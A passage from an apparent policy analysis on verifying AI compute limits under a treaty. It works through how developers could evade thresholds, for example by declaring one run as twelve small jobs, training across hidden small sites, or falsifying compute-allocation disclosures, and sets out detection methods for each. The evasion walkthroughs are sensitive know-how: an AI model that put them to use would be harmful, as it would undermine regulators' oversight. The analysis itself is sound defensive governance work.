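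A falling cap also brings more people under the rules. At 10^25 FLOP, a treaty body has to watch a small number of companies, but at 10^22 it would have to watch many more companies and universities. *The Closing Window* argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A lower compute threshold would not deal with reasoning training or distillation either. Writers at Epoch AI concede that regular updates to the threshold could handle progress in pre-training if nothing else were changing. They doubt that updates will be enough in practice, because nobody understands well how much capability each newer method adds per FLOP.

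OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Better algorithms reduce loss just as extra compute does, so a limit on loss would not require estimating algorithmic progress. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

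A lab could also cheat on the perplexity measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need technical skill and access to the training code to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start.

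### The build-up of unused progress

If a treaty paused large training runs, researchers could still improve algorithms on small models, then apply those improvements when large runs resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". It could produce a burst of progress once regulators approved new runs. In the meantime, someone could steal the unused methods, or the methods could spread to developers outside the agreement.

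With efficiency tripling every year, a two-year delay would leave labs with a ninefold gain they had never used in a large model. This gain would also help a lab that decided to cheat, because a run that took 90 days at the start of the delay would take ten on the same chips, leaving much less time for an inspector to notice or for an employee to have second thoughts.

Lifland concludes that a slowdown should restrain software progress as well as training runs. Larsen and colleagues, writing three weeks later, accept that almost any slowdown creates some kind of overhang. For example, a company that moves chips away from research can move them back. In their view, an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They add that the parties might lift the limits gradually or never lift them. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on the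 treaty lasting, and the stock of unused methods makes leaving it more tempting each year.

### Limits on experiments and on research

One way to slow algorithmic progress is to limit the compute that researchers can use for experiments, but Barnett's catalogue suggests that such limits would have to be very tight. Half of the 36 inventions would still have been possible if nobody could own more than eight H100s, or if total operations could not exceed the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A quarter of them needed almost no operations. Some of these still needed many chips at once. The research behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many processors, used a negligible number of operations but hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have caught it even if a cap on operations did not.

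The catalogue's lesson is uncertain because it covers published successes and leaves out failed experiments and the secret methods of closed companies. If failures used most of the compute, caps would slow progress more than the catalogue implies. But researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it and look for ideas that need little. Compute requirements have also grown about 2.5-fold a year among inventions that used a significant amount. If current trends continue, a typical invention in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a less severe cap might then slow progress.

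Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect a compute limit to slow discovery somewhat. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at large scale, researchers without large machines will have trouble recognising them. Barnett disagrees with Gundlach's group about how much a limit would slow discovery, and past data cannot settle the question because no leading lab in either study worked under one.

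A limit of eight H100s per company would also make it impossible to serve a popular model to customers. A workable rule would have to separate research from other uses, and Lifland suggests capping the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. Auditors checking compliance would need companies to disclose how they allocate compute, and would have to tell capability experiments from safety work. Researchers might reasonably disagree about which experiments are which, since a better understanding of how models learn can serve both purposes.

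The draft agreement also restricts the research itself. Barnett, who works at the institute that published the draft, agrees that compute caps probably need legal limits alongside them, and accepts that the restrictions would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks. They would also have a treaty body decide which ideas people may pursue. The ban would prohibit work that is lawful under a compute cap, but compliance would be hard to verify because three or four people with a small machine could do that work.

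A proposal called Plan A would require developers to make their algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The parties could then learn how efficient the best methods were without a witness, and adjust a compute threshold accordingly. But a secret project would get the methods too. backslashN considered Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP bad news for the plan, because small unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than its designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities require.

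Limits on research would slow the fall in the compute a dangerous model needs, but Rahman's estimate implies that they would not stop it. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 50% a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins would take 10^22 after about eleven years, and the draft lets anyone do a run below that size without permission.

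## One large training run declared as many small ones

A developer who needs more compute than a rule allows could use it anyway and report it as several smaller runs. This is a form of compute structuring, which means splitting or reshaping computing work so that no part of it triggers a rule. The idea comes from banking, where the US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $108,000 in cash might make twelve deposits of $9,000 at different branches, so that each teller sees only an ordinary deposit below the reporting threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, warned that customers might split training runs across data centers or providers in the same way.

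US law requires a bank to add together the cash that it knows one person has deposited on the same day, and it makes splitting deposits to avoid a report a crime even if the money was earned legally. An AI treaty could copy both rules easily enough, but applying them would be harder because someone would have to discover which jobs are part of the same training run.

### Twelve permitted jobs

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in California, and a developer wants to train a model with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer declares the run as twelve separate jobs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, which puts every job below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. On 10,000 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed, each job would take about three weeks and the whole series a little over eight months.

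Each job after the first starts from the weights, or parameter values, that the previous job produced. Pausing and resuming makes little difference to training, so the twelfth job yields much the same model as one uninterrupted run. Every number in the twelve declarations is true, and the only false claim is that the jobs are separate.

The EU's rule is based on cumulative training compute, so splitting a run would not make it lawful there, but the usual checks might miss the split. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators compare compute estimates based on hardware with those based on model size. This could expose a developer who understated a job, but here both estimates would match the declared figure. The paper also suggests inferring compute from a model's performance, but the twelvefold difference here is well within the known spread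 in efficiency between developers.

The staff have little reason for suspicion either. The technicians who keep the chips running see a job of a permitted size that matches its declaration. They may notice that the job starts by loading weights from a file, but engineers do this whenever they resume a run after a hardware failure or adapt an existing model. The clerk who files the declarations has probably never looked at the weights. If the planner uses several accounts or cloud companies, each company's staff see only some of the jobs.

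The split is harder to hide from the researchers. Whoever chooses the training data and adjusts the settings would probably realise that job seven continues job six. But they may not know that the company has declared the jobs to the authorities as separate runs. The split is a no-witness violation only if the planner ensures that nobody else knows both how the model was trained and what was declared, which seems feasible in a large company but difficult in a small one.

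### Adding the pieces together

Cloud companies could look for split runs using data they mostly already collect. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out a method with two algorithms. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers check customers' identities and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. The paper would count the method as a success if it forced a cheat to take three years or more, because other developers would have overtaken the cheat by then.

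The first algorithm sorts individual jobs. If a customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts the declaration. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with thresholds. The first is the total number of operations, calculated from the hardware's theoretical speed and the job's length. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 here, to allow for jobs that are parts of something larger. The second is speed in operations per second, with a threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. The third is bandwidth, the rate at which servers exchange data, with a threshold near the speed of the fast links in AI data centers.

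A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training. A job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is excluded.

The second algorithm takes one customer's remaining jobs and repeats these steps for every stretch of time between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest:

1. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, and divide by the time they took together to get a combined speed.
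2. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and add up their operations.
3. Add up groups that contain both sorts of job.

If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any combined speed reaches the speed threshold, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

The method would catch the developer in the example early. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is more than nine times as fast, so the developer would be on the inspection list during the first job. The total would reach 10^26 after the sixth job instead of the twelfth, because the provider counts the operations the chips could have done at full speed.

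The second algorithm needs a small change to expose jobs run in sequence. As written, it totals only jobs that are running or waiting to run, so the provider would also have to keep finished jobs on the list.

### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding unnecessary activity, since the job still has to perform every operation that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) give a physical reason in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Working out how to adjust a model's parameters takes about twice as many operations as producing an output, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as processing it. Seferis and Fist's argument is sound for total operations. It is weaker for training speed and communication between servers, because a developer can train more slowly and newer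 methods need less communication.

Many honest customers would also exceed the low thresholds. Seferis and Fist don't estimate how many. They accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer violations, and expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. But a company could exceed the speed threshold by renting 1,100 H100s for one day, which would cost about $53,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the world's clouds held ten million H100s, up to about 9,400 customers could be over that threshold at any one time. The real number would be much lower, since a few companies rent most of the chips, but it could easily be more than inspectors could visit.

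Raising the speed threshold tenfold would cut that maximum to about 940. A developer could then reach 10^26 FLOP in less than four months without exceeding the new threshold, and only the running total would reveal the violation.

A provider could shorten the list by checking what the chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses basic readings such as power draw and temperature to separate training from other work. It was 98.2% accurate and mistook other work for training in 3.06% of samples. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, a provider with 10,000 jobs, ten of them hidden training, would get about 306 false alarms along with the ten real ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that catching split runs depends on each host's ability to recognise training. This is true when customers lie about what a job is for, but the developer in the example openly declares twelve training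 jobs, so recognising them as training gives the provider no new information.

The method also depends on knowing who the customer is, because it adds up each customer's jobs separately. Twelve subsidiaries of one company would look like twelve small customers. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could record their customers' corporate structure and ultimate owners, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They also note that a provider's records are less valuable when the provider and the developer are closely linked or are the same company. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

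Using many providers at once may be difficult for the cheating developer too. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that just finding more than ten with enough capacity would be a formidable challenge, and that this is likely to get harder as training runs grow. But a developer who runs the jobs one after another needs only one provider. Training runs are also less certain to keep growing, now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models have taken less than 10^26 FLOP.

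Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails in one case, when simultaneous jobs hardly need to exchange data. Suppose two providers each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, sending the whole model once means moving 200 gigabytes, and sending it for each of 100,000 updates means moving 20 million gigabytes. Even a thousandfold reduction would leave 20,000 gigabytes, which a provider could notice. But if a developer could train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end, almost no traffic would connect the jobs.

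Seferis and Fist doubted that this would work at the frontier, because the experiments they knew of involved models of at most a billion parameters. That evidence is now out of date, since Rahman cites a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by 2026. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers parallel splitting significantly more feasible than before, but is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. It expects detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share information.

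A regulator could respond by adding up the compute used in all of a customer's simultaneous training jobs, whether or not the jobs exchange data. Any company that trains many unrelated models would then look like a violator.

### Linking runs through their weights

Training twelve unrelated models can use exactly as much compute as training a single model in twelve parts. But when a single model is trained in parts, every job after the first starts from trained weights instead of the random weights a new model starts from.

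In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) anticipated this form of cheating and proposed requiring developers to generate the starting weights of every run from a known formula and a short number called a seed. An inspector could then run the formula with that seed and check that it produces the same weights. A developer could not realistically find a seed that happens to produce trained weights, because a 256-bit seed allows only 2^256 starting points, while the part of a model stored on a single chip has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, even with each weight rounded to one bit.

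A strict version of this rule would forbid companies from adapting existing models, which they do constantly and lawfully. A more practical version would let a job start from trained weights if the developer named the job that produced them and counted that job's running total of compute toward the new one. In the example, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of the second job, above the European threshold, and would pass 10^26 during the twelfth.

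Developers could still lie about where a job began, so Shavit also wanted chips to record evidence. At random moments, each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes if the weights do. The developer would later have to provide a training record showing how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would test parts of the record by recomputation. In the example, an honest record for any job after the first would show starting weights that no seed could have generated. Shavit estimated that inspecting about 60 of 100,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run slightly larger than this one. Splitting the run should not reduce that chance much, because the chips would still do the same work.

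Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging is one to five years away. Shavit also left an important problem open, since nobody could prove that a developer couldn't fake a convincing training record.

Researchers have since made such records more practical, mainly to help scientists trust one another's results. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed chain of records in which each update has a fingerprint of the weights before and after it. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, and a checker replays a random sample of the updates, such as 1%. In tests on models of up to two billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. *SciCheck* (2026) similarly requires the developer to commit to the starting and finishing weights of each segment before learning which segments the checker will re-run.

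These systems establish that a declared job took place as described, but that alone doesn't show whether it continued another job. In Liu and Sharma's system, the checker must already know the starting weights. If inspectors accepted whatever starting weights a developer supplied, all twelve jobs would receive valid certificates. But the system also lets a checker test whether a set of weights belongs to a recorded run. Inspectors could use that test to compare each job's starting weights with the other jobs' finished models, and a match would show that one job continued another.

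If the developer has kept no records, the weights may still show a connection between the runs. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare patterns within the layers of two models to see whether they share an ancestor. Their score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models in tests on small models, including one set with about 30 million parameters. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the architecture of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. The score did not change when Thakur and Khoury rearranged the weights without changing the models' behaviour, but simpler comparisons became less reliable or failed.

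This test works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. It shows that models are related, but not which came first. Twelve models that a company had separately adapted from one lawful ancestor would all be related, as would twelve consecutive stages of a secret run. Inspectors would need dates or training records to tell the two cases apart. Thakur and Khoury also did not test whether the signal survives months of further training at frontier scale.

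Ancestry checks could at least be done with a small part of each model. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, instead of the full 15 gigabytes for one with seven billion parameters. It also reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, have no documented parent, so a treaty body that relied on voluntary records would start with large gaps.

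### Hidden sites

In the example, the authorities have a declaration for every piece of the run and lack only the information that connects them. A developer could instead spread the work over many small sites and declare none of it. Customer totals and weight records would then be useless, because nobody would submit them. Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could investigate how they had been used.

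Rahman, of MIRI, concludes from a simulation that training dispersed over many small, unregistered sites could exceed every compute threshold that governments have enacted or researchers have proposed. The draft agreement, which MIRI published, already forbids this because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But the operator of one small site could deny being part of anything larger, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges.

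The table gives Rahman's ratings of the possible countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
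| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Bandwidth limits would have to slow down ordinary households' internet connections to be of any use, and most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitoring it would reveal little. A chip registry is more promising because dispersed training is inefficient, so the developer needs more chips than it would in a single large data center and has more to hide. The registry's high rating assumes that chips have built-in location verification, which existing chips lack. Many of them can't be upgraded to add it, so this gap will last until they wear out or become obsolete.

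The memory rule closes a gap in the draft agreement, which originally defined a cluster only by its processing speed. MIRI has changed the definition to include any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman estimates that this would force a cheat to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Someone would have to buy, install and maintain the equipment at each additional site.

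Rahman expects whistleblowers to be more useful against a network of hidden sites than against a single secret data center, which a small team could run, because everyone who works on the network is a potential witness. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial offences 10–30% of the resulting penalty. MIRI says it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network.

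This is probably too confident, because a technician who sees a site may not recognise it as part of a violation. A few servers in a rented room are lawful on their own, and the technician may believe they produce film effects. Suppose a network employs 300 people, and each person who understands its purpose has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If all 300 understand, the chance of at least one report that year is about 95%. If only 30 do, it falls to 26%. That is still well above the 4% for a circle of four, and the secrecy might make some technicians suspicious. Inspectors could raise the chance of a report by telling people in such jobs what a forbidden network would look like.

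Some critics think dispersed computing will eventually defeat this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if dispersed training continues to scale. Rahman answers that no single countermeasure would stop a determined state, but that together they would make such an operation hard to keep secret.

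Rahman also recommends a tool used to enforce banking law. Just as investigators can trace a large sum through many small deposits, auditors could look for a large purchase of chips divided among many buyers. Rahman considers spending on this scale easy to detect when the buyer is a private company in a market economy. A government with a secret budget would be much harder to audit, and its technicians would have more to fear from speaking up.

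## False declarations known only to a few executives

A company could declare a false total. Many people help produce a declaration, but very few see both the final total and the records behind it, so a handful of executives may be able to change the total without anyone else knowing.

### How a company would build a declaration

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by Dean and Larsen in November 2026, gives a detailed design for such a declaration. In a compute allocation disclosure, a company regularly reports how it divided its computing among research, customers and other uses. It could use these reports to prove that it had moved chips away from making its models more capable. In the blog version, Dean and Larsen suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which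 AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

The disclosure starts with a log of every job on the company's chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and how many GPU-hours the job used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log also lists the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. For customer use, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed, whether any of that text later feeds into training, and a transcript, unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.

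AI classifiers and staff then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities, even if it also makes them safer. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its capacity stood idle.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7% is idle. The last 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the text this produces, so it counts towards capabilities and brings that total to 66%. After a slowdown, the capabilities total falls to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%.

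The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

### Who could notice a false figure

Someone could introduce a falsehood at any of these stages, but the number of people in a position to notice shrinks towards the end.

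| Stage | Possible falsehood | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Jobs on one cluster never reach the log | Engineers who run the cluster or the logging software |
| Classification | A manager labels a capabilities project as safety research | The project's researchers, if they see the label, and whoever reviews it |
| Adding up | An analyst gives one type of chip too little weight or leaves out a category | The few other analysts who work on the totals |
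| Signature | An executive changes the final share | Anyone who has seen both the analysts' total and the filed version |

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, for a total capacity of 350,000 H100-equivalents. If capabilities research occupies 25,000 of the newer chips, it uses 62,500 H100-equivalents, or 17.9% of the total, which is over a 15% cap. If someone enters a conversion ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.5, the same research appears to use 37,500 of 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is exactly 15%. Every log entry is still true, and a researcher who looks up the hours for their own project will find them correct.

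Publishing the ratios makes that trick risky, because anyone who knows the chips could object. An omitted category would be harder to spot. An executive could leave out a cluster that a subsidiary rents, or move some research into the idle category. The idle category is convenient because idle chips have no user, code or transcript to check.

To leave no witness, a lie in a public declaration has to be small enough that no team can detect it from its own share of the computing. A real cut from 66% to 20% would take away about 70% of the computing used for capabilities work, so if a company announced such a cut and nobody lost any chips, its researchers would know the figure was false. If the company reports 15% but uses 21%, each team knows its own quota but probably can't work out the total. A confidential declaration to a treaty body would allow larger lies, since most staff would never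 see the figure.

The only people who know the declaration is false might then be an analyst, the finance chief, a lawyer and the chief executive. With so few people, a report within a year would be unlikely even at the illustrative 1% rate.

WorldCom, an American telecoms company, falsified its accounts at a similarly late stage. In 2001 and early 2002, its headquarters accountants reclassified about $3.8 billion in fees for using other companies' networks from running costs to investments, which made the company look profitable. The bills were genuine. The report of WorldCom's special investigative committee (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) describes how the accountants made the changes on instructions from senior finance managers, often after the quarter had ended. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries by searching the computerised general ledger. The company had repeatedly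 refused to give its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, access to this ledger.

### What an auditor would have to check

According to Lifland, an audit of compute allocation has to establish both that the computing visible to the auditors followed the claimed split and that the company did no other computing out of their sight. A company can cheat by misreporting how it used the visible computing or by hiding other computing from the auditors.

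Auditors can guard against a false total by recalculating it from the raw logs. Executives would then gain nothing by changing the final figure and would have to falsify logs or labels instead. They would probably need help from engineers or researchers, who are potential witnesses. Auditing can therefore make whistleblowers more useful even if the auditors never catch anyone.

This depends on how much the auditors can see. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group that includes Lifland, Dean and Larsen, distinguishes several levels of access. At the lowest, auditors see only public information. Above that, they might get answers to high-level questions, get employee-level access to company systems, or be placed inside the company. They might also measure compute use directly. Auditors who received only answers and summaries would be in much the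 same position as Arthur Andersen at WorldCom.

Companies have begun to offer more than that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor such figures with much the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

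Auditors could also compare the log with the company's capacity. A million chips can supply 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 302 million, the other 34 million, about 10%, should be idle time, and electrical measurements could help confirm that. But these measurements may also rely on an honest declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from a recording what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

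The total number of chips also needs an outside check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for running models. These estimates could expose a company that left out a very large cluster, but they are probably too rough to reveal a lie of a few percentage points.

A lab could also move some research to another company. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a lab that has an outside firm use AI to generate training data and send back the best of it. The lab's own logs would be complete and correct, even though it had in effect used another company's chips for capabilities work. The group suggests that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An auditor would then have to check purchases and contracts as well as chips.

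### Misclassification and the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that some risks would remain even with better reporting channels, including deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and misclassified work. Misclassification can occur without explicit deception. A researcher who wants more chips has a reason to describe a project as safety research, and a manager who wants to stay under the cap has little reason to object. Many small, defensible choices could add up to a false total without anyone intending it.

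A good definition of capabilities work would reduce the problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that still works when companies adjust or redescribe their projects to escape it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no room for extra safety research under the cap. Their own definition has exceptions, and they would rather include a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

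The AI Futures Project would mostly avoid having to classify research as safety or capabilities work. It suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would be funding work that also benefits its competitors. The arrangement is clever, but it works only for compute that the company admits to using for research. A company could avoid both classification and publication by falsely declaring the same chips idle.

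Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to exploit the method's weaknesses. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They reached this estimate by reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not by auditing a company that was trying to cheat. They also say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

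How much the 6% matters depends on what it is a share of. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a company that declares 15% might be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it means six percentage points of all the company's compute, the real share could be 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, six points would be 60,000 chips. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP, the level that the draft agreement bans, in about nine hours. An error of that size might be acceptable in a slowdown meant to shift most computing to customers, but it could conceal many violations of a strict limit on training.

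An error estimate based on the random sample of projects may not apply to deliberate lies. Suppose mislabelled projects use 10% of the compute declared as non-capabilities work. A sample of 30, drawn in proportion to compute, would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they use only 2%, the chance is about 45% for one report and 95% over five reports. These odds are good, but they depend on a complete list of projects and honest descriptions. Executives who control the list could remove a project before the draw.

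### Evidence from corporate fraud

There is far more evidence about executives' false statements in company accounts than about their false statements on AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, only 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed a significant number.

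In 82% of the cases in which employees came forward under their own names, they said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards still seem to have encouraged reporting. In health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were unlikely.

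These percentages cover only frauds that somebody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny from investors and journalists. Dyck and colleagues compared how often existing frauds came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the extra discoveries were frauds that would normally have stayed secret.

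"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates how many frauds go undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the auditor collapsed. It concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The true detection rate could be lower, because the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. It could be higher if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies, although the paper argues that they were not.

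For the 2024 edition of its *Occupational Fraud* report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases that fraud examiners had investigated. Owners and executives committed 19% of them, with a median loss of $500,000, compared with $60,000 for ordinary employees. Tips exposed 43% of all cases, and external audits exposed 3%.

The high share of cases found through tips is not very reassuring for a treaty. Most of these cases involved theft from an employer, where money goes missing and a colleague or supplier may notice. A false compute declaration takes nothing from anyone inside the company. The association's sample also leaves out frauds that nobody found, so it can't show how often a small group of executives succeeds in keeping a fraud secret.

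### The Volkswagen emissions case

Outsiders can sometimes expose a false declaration by measuring what it describes. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The software limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, during the test and relaxed the controls on the road. Volkswagen told regulators that the cars met the standards. About 11 million vehicles worldwide eventually had the software.

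In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the high readings were hard to blame on the equipment or on diesel engines in general.

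The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, while regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 models. The prospect of having no new diesel cars to sell probably put more immediate pressure on the company than a future fine. A treaty body that could refuse permission for new training runs would have similar leverage.

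An insider also helped, but late. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, an employee disobeyed superiors in August 2015 and told California regulators that the cars treated emissions differently in tests. The same document describes about 40 employees deleting records as the investigation progressed. If 40 people had known since 2006, when engineers began designing the software, and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of nine years' silence would have been only 3%. At the rate Grimes estimated for the FBI laboratory, it would have been 92%.

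Knowledge of Volkswagen's deception was not limited to a few executives, because engineers had to write the software. Changing one number in a compute disclosure takes fewer accomplices. It would also be harder to check from outside, because outsiders can't buy a company's research cluster and see what it has been doing, the way they can buy a car and measure its exhaust. An auditor whose tests are predictable may be falsely reassured, as the emissions laboratories were.

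### Penalties for false statements

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures through a channel where misreporting is punished, starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

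These fines are tiny for the companies involved. If a company filed 26 false reports in a year and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $26 million in California and $76 million in New York. The total is less than Josh You's estimate of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. Reputational damage could cost the company much more, but only if someone discovered the lie.

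Both laws fine the company rather than the person who signs. Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the disclosures to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' regular financial reports. Anyone who willfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

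Personal liability gives an honest chief executive a strong reason to question the figures that staff supply. Dean and Larsen expect disclosure rules to encourage such checking, which should help against misclassification and against conspiracies among junior staff. Personal liability should also deter some executives from lying. But once several people have signed or prepared a false report, the threat of prison gives each a stronger reason to stay silent. Regulators could offer immunity to the first who confesses, as American competition authorities do for price-fixing cartels.

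Employees who aren't in on the secret but might see evidence of it need protection too. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an analyst who adds up GPU-hours may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that analyst for reporting a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but this may not reassure someone deciding whether to risk a career.

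The AI Futures Project suggests that, with harsh enough penalties, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute allocation within the United States, although it would prefer to have auditors as well. This is plausible for a large lie that many researchers could recognise, but if only four people know that a declared total is false, interviews with everyone else would produce honest answers that don't reveal the lie.

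### When the government directs the falsehood

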